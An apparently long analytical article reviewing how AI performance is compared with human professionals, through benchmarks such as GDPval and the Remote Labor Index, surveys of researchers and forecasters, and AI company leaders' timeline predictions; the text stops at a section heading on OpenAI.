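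In the first results, from September 2025, graders rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%. Because ties count in the AI's favor, an AI equal to the professionals would score more than 50%. If it tied 14% of the time, it would win 43% and score 57%. Opus 4.1 was therefore slightly worse than the professionals on these tasks, and GPT-5.2 Pro was clearly better.

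OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no GDPval score. It instead reports that the model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which also covers many occupations. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on that test in November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2系列* (2026).

An AI that does well in these comparisons may still save professionals little time, because someone has to check its work. GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times as fast as professionals, who took 404 minutes on average, but reviewing an AI's attempt took 109 minutes. GPT-5's work was good enough 39% of the time. If a professional reviews every attempt and redoes the other 61%, the average task takes 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. With a 74% success rate and the same review time, the average task would take about 218 minutes, half of them spent on review.

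The calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Other experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts to be catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. The win rate counts each of these the same as a usable report that was slightly worse than the human's.

### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mostly from work that clients had already paid for. They bought samples of past projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240, including animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours.

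The AI gets the client's brief and input files and must deliver finished work. Three evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's version, knowing which is which. The AI succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

In October 2025 the best system, an AI agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, earning $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of all AI submissions, missing parts in 36%, and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One example of a failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

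Import AI (2026) reported that the top score had reached 16.1% by July 2026, a figure since revised to 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* attributes the top score to Claude Fable 5, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the increase came from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The 2026 models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the project reached its spending limit. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports an original limit of $30 per project. The limit later rose to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. These changes make the test a better measure of what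 AI can do, but they also make the models appear to have improved faster than they did.

The odds of success grew about sevenfold in nine months. If they kept growing at that rate, AI would complete half the projects by early 2027. Progress in the models alone would probably take longer to reach that point, because some of the growth came from raising the time limit from one hour to 24, a gain that won't recur every year.

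The project also tried replacing human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge had been adjusted to match human verdicts on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human evaluators. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it was poor at finding faults that appear only when someone opens the files in the right software. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive bathroom picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

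### Why the two scores are so far apart

GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, so most of the difference must come from the tests rather than the models.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals wrote | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual product | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, video, audio and designs |
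| Graders | Professionals who don't know which work is human | Trained evaluators who do know |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

One possible explanation is that a whole project has more parts that can fail. If a project needs five separate pieces of work, and AI has an independent 74% chance of doing each one well enough, it succeeds at all five only 22% of the time. On GDPval, AI did worse on longer tasks, but on the Remote Labor Index its success rate was no lower for projects that had taken people longer. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, which the Center for AI Safety concludes doesn't hold across such varied work. AI may take minutes to make digital art that takes a person hours, but it still can't do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music.

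The type of product seems to matter more. The few Remote Labor Index projects that AI completed in 2025 were mainly audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data visualizations. AI often failed when it had to check and correct something visual or interactive. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do much better. AI would probably have scored much higher from the start on a version of the Remote Labor Index made up mainly of written reports.

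Clearer instructions probably explain less than one might expect, because both tests supply all the information a worker needs, which makes them easier than ordinary office work. When OpenAI cut the GDPval instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5's results got worse. APEX-Agents, a third test that Brand and Burnham reviewed, mixes the relevant files with irrelevant ones. Its tasks in banking, consulting and law take people only about two hours, yet the top score in February 2026 was 30%. Its makers also revised the tasks to be harder for AI, so the irrelevant files may not be the main reason for the low score.

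Each of these percentages depends on which tasks the test makers chose, and a different choice could have changed it by tens of percentage points. None of them measures the share of human work that AI can do.

### How to put many tests on one scale

Instead of relying on a single test, researchers can combine the results of many. The difficulty is that models from different years have rarely taken the same ones, because tests that were hard in 2022 are too easy to be useful now. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. Their formula is

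score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The formula can also be written as ln(score / (1 − score)) = a(C − D), so each score gives the distance between one model and one test.

Here is a small invented example with three models and two tests:

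| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not taken |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not taken | 73% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we set a to 1 for both tests and the difficulty of the easy test to 0.

1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability is also 0.
2. Model B scores 88% on the easy test. Since ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, its capability is 2.
3. Model B scores 27% on the hard test. Since ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1, the test is 1 unit above Model B, at 3.
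4. Model C scores 73% on the hard test. Since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, its capability is 4.

Models A and C never took the same test, but the scale puts them 4 units apart. It also predicts that Model A would score about 5% on the hard test and Model C about 98% on the easy one. These estimates all depend on Model B, the only model that took both tests. If Model B had scored 12% on the hard test instead of 27%, the estimates for that test and for Model C would both be one unit higher.

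Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, then computed the values that best fitted the remaining scores. On the resulting scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Progress seems to have sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI uses the same method for its capabilities index, but with different units.

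Rating capability on a single scale is a simplification. Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than the scale predicted and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The problem is greater when the scale includes people, because their strengths differ from AI's much more than one company's models differ from another's.

### Where people fall on the scale

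In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the scale by treating each group of them as if it were another model. If chemists in the invented example scored 50% on the hard test, their capability would be 3, above Model B and below Model C. The lab took its human scores from published studies and estimated five levels:

| Group | Capability | When AI passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
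| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet by March 2026 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Projected for October 2027 |

The lab gives a 95% range of May 2027 to March 2028 for the last date. It says all of these results apply only to technical and scientific benchmarks, and warns that expert-level scores don't mean AI can replace experts at work.

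The levels rest on little human data, with only two to four scores for most groups. The domain experts' level depends mainly on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on MMLU, whose makers estimated the "expert" score rather than testing experts. Committees of experts have only two scores. One measures how often experts agreed with one another about finance. The other comes from a competition in which about 40 mathematics students and specialists, working in teams for four and a half hours, together solved 35% of a set of FrontierMath problems.

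There are only two scores for top performers, both 90%. One belongs to the best player on GeoBench, which tests recognizing places from images, and the other to a three-time olympiad gold medalist who took a mathematics test. The level that AI is forecast to pass in October 2027 is therefore based on two people, so the forecast isn't evidence about the best surgeons, engineers or judges.

Small differences between human samples can also move the dates considerably. The lab lists two expert results for GPQA Diamond, 81.2% and 69.7%, from different groups of specialists. In the formula, that gap equals 0.63 units of capability if a is 1 and half that if a is 2. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the choice of group could move the date on which AI passed the experts by about seven to fourteen months.

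The projection also assumes fast progress. GPT-5 was at 2.81 on the lab's scale in August 2025, 1.72 units below the top performers. AI would close that gap by about autumn 2028 at the long-run rate that Ho and colleagues found, or by early 2028 at the faster rate since April 2024. Closing it by October 2027 would require about 0.8 units a year. The comparison is approximate because the lab recalculated the scale with fewer benchmarks.

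The choice that most affects the result is the lab's removal of eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and visual puzzles that people find easy. With all 38 included, average people ranked above domain experts because the groups had taken different tests. Average people mostly had scores on common-sense questions, which count as difficult on the scale because AI struggled with them, while experts mostly had scores on hard science. Leaving out the eight benchmarks puts the human groups in a sensible order, but it also removes much of the evidence that people were still ahead of AI at some things.

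### From a test score to all expert work

The lab's result supports the claim that AI now answers well-defined technical questions better than many specialists. A test would have to cover far more expert work to support a claim about most of it. GDPval covers 44 occupations from a list of 831. These make up a large part of the digital economy, but up to 40% of the work in each can be non-digital, and the test excludes that work.

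Researchers disagree about whether tests should cover more fields. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI's early revenue will come from a few sectors where the most capable models are worth their high price. Their test covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% in early November 2026. The test is a reasonable way to compare the strongest models, but it can't show whether AI exceeds experts in most occupations because it deliberately omits many of them.

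The tests also exclude similar kinds of work within each field, so adding more occupations wouldn't be enough. GDPval has no tasks that require talking to other people, using a company's own software, or relying on knowledge that nobody has written down. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, team management and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions make grading practical but remove much of the open-ended work at which AI may be weaker, so the scores probably overstate how well AI would do a whole job. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score could still be worse than people at the work they left out.

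Brand and Burnham expect that AI systems with very high scores on such tests would change professional jobs without eliminating them. People would spend less time producing documents and designs and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

An employer can test this more directly by giving AI the work its employees do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, including the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. None met the organization's standard for its employees. One research organization's tasks don't represent the whole economy either, but the result is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of the lab's scale, on which AI had already passed domain experts in 2025.

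## What surveys of AI researchers and forecasters predict

No test yet covers most expert work, so forecasts of when AI will exceed experts at nearly all of it depend heavily on judgment. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about this since 2016, and the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a regular panel in 2025. The median dates in these surveys are around the middle of the century, or much later for one version of the question. The AI Futures Project, which builds detailed models, expects AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027. Part of this gap exists because the questions differ more than they seem to.

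### Who answers the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, inviting people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The 2016 and 2022 rounds drew on two conferences. The 2023 round drew on five conferences and a journal, which yielded about 21,800 names (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). AI Impacts had working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and 2,778 people (15%) responded.

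A low response rate biases a survey's results if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI were less likely to open it. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic vaguely in its invitations and offering everyone $50, after a small trial showed that payment increased responses.

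AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person on its list. Among those who did, about 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, compared with 58% of all respondents. Background made more difference to the expected dates, as respondents who had attended university in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others did. These checks are reassuring about seniority, but they can't show what the 85% of people who didn't take part would have said.

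### From three answers to one curve

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". In 2023, 1,714 people answered. Half gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

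Each person therefore provides three points, each pairing a year with a probability. AI Impacts turns them into a forecast in three steps:

1. It fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. The curve gives that person's implied probability for every year.
2. For each year, it takes the average of everyone's probabilities.
3. It finds the year in which the average reaches 50%.

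Here is an invented example with two respondents:

| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Respondent B | 2% | 10% | 51% |
| Average | 26% | 50% | 75% |

The combined forecast is 2040, but A's median is 2030 and B's is about 2060. The 26% chance by 2030 comes almost entirely from A.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that averaging them gives early dates a higher chance than the median respondent did. The published forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and the 10% is due in good part to a minority who expected it very soon. Adamczewski also notes that a gamma curve can match two points exactly but not always three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98%. Using more flexible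 curves barely changed the combined result, though, so averaging affects it more than curve fitting does.

Whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability has a larger effect. When AI Impacts asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be 50% likely, the median answer was 20 years away. When it asked other respondents for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%. After the fitting and averaging, the respondents asked for years gave a date 17 years away, and those asked for probabilities gave one 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. The 2047 date therefore combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

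### How the date has moved

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two. The 2023 survey's longer list of venues doesn't explain the change, because respondents from the original two conferences had much the same opinions as everyone else.

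Predictions about specific tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 narrower tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and the expected dates moved earlier by only one year on average. Researchers expected 11 of the tasks later than before. Forecasts of distant dates can shift more, but the 13-year change in the broader forecast seems to reflect a general change of mood more than a reassessment of when AI would be able to do particular things.

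Forecasts haven't always moved earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey that included some of the people surveyed in 2016. As a group, these people gave 2062 in the first survey and 2076 in the second.

The date predicted in the AI Impacts surveys stayed about the same for six years and then moved much earlier. This doesn't fit well with moving-horizon bias, a pattern Sarma and colleagues mention in which forecasters place AGI about 15 to 25 years away whenever someone asks. If researchers were only repeating the same number of years, the date should have moved later with each survey.

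AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024, but ten months later its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". Todd has since cited one result, a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI will solve a famous open mathematics problem. The 2023 respondents put a similar achievement 27 years away, in 2050, so on this question at least, researchers' forecasts had not moved earlier by the end of 2024.

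### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts worded the question about human-level AI differently for another 774 people, asking when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The forecast date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines that can do every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

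AI Impacts assigned people to the two questions at random, so the difference comes from the questions rather than from who answered them. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science, so those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The curve for tasks reaches 80% in 2110. For disruption alone to reduce that to about 50%, respondents would have to assign a 38% chance to a disaster that permanently stopped AI (1 − 0.5/0.8).

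Examples may also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common choices were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate, quite possibly their own, may well give a later date than someone who has only read the phrase "every task".

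The word "occupation" may also have made people think of physical work, or of workers actually being replaced, even though the question said to ignore adoption. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the published results don't distinguish between them. AI Impacts could test the effect of the examples by asking some people about all occupations without the preceding questions.

Respondents also disagreed much more about occupations. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. The average therefore reflects few respondents' views, and it rises so slowly that it doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

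Adamczewski combines the answers to both questions and takes the median instead of the mean. This gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski recommends reporting the range from 2048 to 2103 as well as the middle year, along with how much people disagree. A quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it a chance above 60%.

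Combining the answers stops people from quoting only 2047, which Adamczewski found has been reported far more widely than 2116, but it doesn't make the result more accurate. If two versions of nearly the same question give dates 69 years apart, at least one is badly wrong, and the midpoint could be wrong too. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the answers is an improvement, and very little confidence in the choice of the median.

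Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, because the questions' wording stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Researchers clearly became more impressed with AI that year, however they interpreted the questions.

### What researchers expect afterwards

AI Impacts also asked how likely machines were to become vastly better than people at every profession once high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existed. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within 30 years.

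Some respondents instead considered the argument for an intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI does nearly all research and speeds up further progress in AI, which makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. About 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely. The median answers to these questions have hardly changed since 2016, even though the expected date of HLMI has shifted.

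### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its panel, LEAP, because it saw little work that systematically mapped the full range of opinion, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel has more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and is due to run for three years. Unlike AI Impacts, the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can measure how individuals' views change.

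Its experts are also a broader group. Of the 277 who answered the second survey, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at think tanks.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in the eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The standard of human performance is fixed at its 2025 level, so the target doesn't move if professionals get better by using AI.

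The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that such a system exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it does. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance. The median year for that agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Those years leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. If there is an 80% chance overall, and half of that falls by 2050, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The experts' other dates can be adjusted in the same way:

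| Year | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Even on this strict definition, the experts' forecasts imply about a one in five chance of AGI by 2039, rising to 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians that may belong to different people. Still, the claim that "experts expect AGI by 2050" slightly overstates their view.

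A footnote to the institute's article defines the target differently, as AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This standard is higher than the 90th percentile, but it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation. If panelists had different definitions in mind, some of their disagreement is about what the question means.

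### How the three groups differ

The eighth survey repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
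|---|---|---|---|
| Average level expected, 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Average level expected, 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| AI able to do 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The superforecasters raised their estimates about twice as much as the experts did. They were the more cautious group in the 2022 tournament, but they now give slightly earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and software tasks. The public still expects the least progress and has changed its estimates the least.

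Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The superforecasters have therefore revised their forecasts in the right direction. However, nearly three-quarters of the panelists who answered both times stayed within one level of their earlier estimate.

### What the 23% means

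The panel's best-known forecast about 2030 is also its most disputed. In its first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. In its November 2025 report, it listed the experts' answer for the rapid scenario as 23% and presented this as the probability of rapid progress by 2030.

Critics objected that the institute had instead asked panelists to estimate what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. According to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute accepted the objection and corrected the report. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

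Two forecasters can expect the same share of a panel to call AI progress rapid while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. Suppose one is sure that progress by 2030 will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The other sees a 20% chance of progress so fast that 95% of panelists would call it rapid, and otherwise expects only 5% to do so. The second forecaster's answer is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5%, which is also 23%.

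The institute asked in this way because no official statistic will show in 2030 whether progress has been "rapid", and a vote of the panel provides something to score the forecasts against. The AGI question also depends on a vote, but it asks for the probability of a single event, that a majority will agree. Wording the 2030 question like that would have avoided the problem.

Critics also complained that the slow scenario was already ambitious, since it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less had no lower scenario to choose, so some of the support for the slow scenario may come from people who expected very little progress. Readers can't tell from the three shares how many did.

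### Why the models give earlier dates

Definitions account for some of the gap. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, and in 2023 researchers thought AI wouldn't be able to install the wiring in a new house for another 17 years. An AI that outperformed every scientist, lawyer and programmer but couldn't wire a house wouldn't qualify as HLMI. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi calls HLMI "a very high bar" for the same reason. The AI Futures Project's milestones concern coding, AI research and other intellectual work, so AI could reach all of them many years before HLMI.

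LEAP excludes physical work but requires success in every other occupation, so the date is when AI succeeds in the last of them. If AI passed the test in 95 of 100 occupations by 2033 and in the other five by 2045, the date would be 2045. The cost limit probably matters less, because AI is already far cheaper than professionals at many of the tasks it can do. Waiting for a majority of the panel to agree could add several years, especially if AI does well on tests but employers still find it inadequate.

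Another survey, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, defines HLMI as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, with no mention of physical work or cost. Among respondents who had also taken the previous year's survey, the median date was 2030. The accurate FrontierMath forecast in that earlier survey gives them some credibility. But Epoch AI describes the survey as tracking something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, and people who find that scenario plausible were probably more likely to take part. These results don't show how much of the 17-year gap between 2030 and 2047 comes from the different definition and how much from the different respondents.

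Forecasts vary widely between groups. Most of the national security specialists in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expect systems like AGI within a few years. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of experts and finds that all had moved their forecasts earlier but none looked especially reliable.

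Researchers and forecasters also disagree about how AI will develop. Models that give early dates usually assume that AI will speed up AI research well before it can do everything else. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to progress from assisting with research to doing it independently, but they disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, which excludes company researchers who don't publish. Its sample may therefore underrepresent the people who see AI's effects on research most directly, though those people also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

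People without a detailed model often start from a base rate, which is how often similar predictions have come true. Few technologies have transformed every occupation in a decade, and many past predictions of human-level AI were wrong, so it is natural to start with a date decades away. Using a base rate makes forecasters less likely to be misled by a convincing argument with a weak step, but also slower to react when the pace of progress changes. Their caution has mostly led them to predict AI milestones too late, at least in narrow domains.

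Surveys also become outdated quickly. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 survey in 2025, two years after the researchers answered it. LEAP publishes within weeks, but its forecasts can still be outdated by then. GPT-6 Astra may already have reached the software milestone that the panel's experts expected by 2030. The panelists also gave their dates for AGI before AI had solved a Millennium problem.

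## What the heads of AI companies predict

The heads of the leading AI companies expect AI to match or exceed experts in most fields between late 2026 and 2029, about 20 years earlier than the survey medians. They see new models before the public does, but they also gain when investors, recruits and governments believe them. Their predictions whose dates have passed mostly concern programming and AI research, so they are better evidence of how well the leaders judge near-term progress than of how well they judge broad capability.

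### Anthropic's date for "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes predictions about "powerful AI". In its March 2025 advice to the White House, Anthropic (2025) defines this as AI that could match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any interface available to a person doing digital work, reason through a task for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots. A Nobel Prize winner is a far higher baseline than the 90th-percentile professional in the LEAP survey, but "most disciplines" could mean anything from just over half of them to nearly all.

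Amodei and Anthropic have worded their forecasts differently. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested that powerful AI could arrive in 2026 at the earliest but might take "much longer", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*. In March 2025 Anthropic's website said more firmly, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The advice summarized on that page said only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". "Expect" presumably implies a probability above 50%, whereas "could emerge as soon as" is compatible with 10%.

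That same month, Amodei gave a later range in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He was 70% or 80% confident that such AI would arrive in two, three or maybe four years, or between March 2027 and March 2029.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that if exponential progress continued, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within "a few years", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The next month, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 90% chance of powerful AI within ten years. He called one to three years a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing". In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if AI's scaling laws, which link computing power to ability, held for another year or two. That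 would put it between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The prediction on Anthropic's website can't be proved wrong until after early 2027. In February Amodei said that powerful AI clearly didn't exist yet, and that everyone in Washington would know if it did. AI has since solved problems that defeated the best mathematicians, but the definition of powerful AI requires comparable ability in most disciplines, and tests in biology, medicine and office work come nowhere near showing that.

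Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote in late 2025 that Anthropic was the only AI company he knew of with official dates for AGI. He worried that it would not revise them during 2026 if they began to look wrong. Amodei's wording in June implies a later date, though readers could easily miss the revision.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Amodei made his best-known short-term prediction in the same March 2025 interview. He thought that in three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. The deadline for 90% was therefore September 10, 2025. Fortune (2026) gave the period as six to nine months instead, which would move the deadline to December.

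Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or whether it included code that people run once and throw away. Software companies usually count merged code, meaning code they have accepted into a shared codebase.

In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt checked the prediction about seven months after Amodei made it. He estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the merged code at Anthropic, and around 90% on a minority of teams. If every useful script is counted, rather than only merged code, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

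AI wrote a much smaller share of code outside Anthropic. DX, which studies software developers' productivity, reported 22% in November 2025, based on developers' own estimates of how much of their merged code AI had written. DX's figure rose to 27.4% in early 2026, and its *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports 51.9% for the second quarter.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. According to a footnote, estimates of 90% or more by the company's leaders also include scripts and experimental code.

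| What counts | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 | Was 90% by September 2025 right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All useful code at Anthropic | Closer to 90% than 50% | 90% or more | Roughly |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | Over 80% | No, at least several months late |
| Merged code across many companies | 22% | 51.9% | No, and still far from it |

Amodei was talking about programming in general, so the last row is the most natural reading of his prediction. In the spring of 2026, the odds that AI wrote a given piece of code nearly tripled in a quarter. At that pace, AI's share would reach 90% around the end of the year, making the prediction 15 months late. At the previous quarter's pace, it would reach 90% in early 2028, about two and a half years late.

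Even the figure for merged code depends on which lines Anthropic leaves out. Anthropic counts code from older automatic tools as not written by Claude, although no person wrote it either. If, for example, Claude wrote 82% of the merged lines, automatic tools produced 9% and people wrote 9%, Claude's share would be 82% of all the lines but 90% (82/91) of the lines written by Claude or a person.

Greenblatt also scored the prediction. He read "three to six months" as a 65% chance within six months and judged the outcome by merged code at Anthropic, which gives a Brier score of 0.65², or 0.42. That is worse than the 0.25 Amodei would have scored by giving even odds.

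The second half of the prediction is harder to judge, because "we may be in a world" is true of any outcome that has a reasonable chance of happening. In January 2026, two months before that deadline, Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that AI wrote all of his code and "pretty much 100%" of the company's, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's own figure for May was more than 80% of merged code, so Cherny was either counting differently or exaggerating.

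Amodei told Patel that his forecast of AI writing 90% of code had come true "at least at some places", but called it "a very weak criterion". People had thought he was predicting that companies would need 90% fewer programmers. He listed several harder milestones that would come before that, such as AI doing 90% and then 100% of the tasks in today's programming jobs, including testing and setting up computers.

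The 2026 working paper *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* uses data on more than 100,000 developers and estimates that successive AI coding tools together increased the number of code changes by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor measure of how much more software people finish.

Amodei made a stronger prediction at Davos in January 2026, when he said that AI might be six to twelve months away from handling most or all of software engineers' work. In February he told Patel that AI would be able to do programming from start to finish in one or two years. The period he gave in January ends in a month, and the one he gave in February ends in early 2028, so the second prediction could still come true if the first does not.

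### OpenAI's research intern

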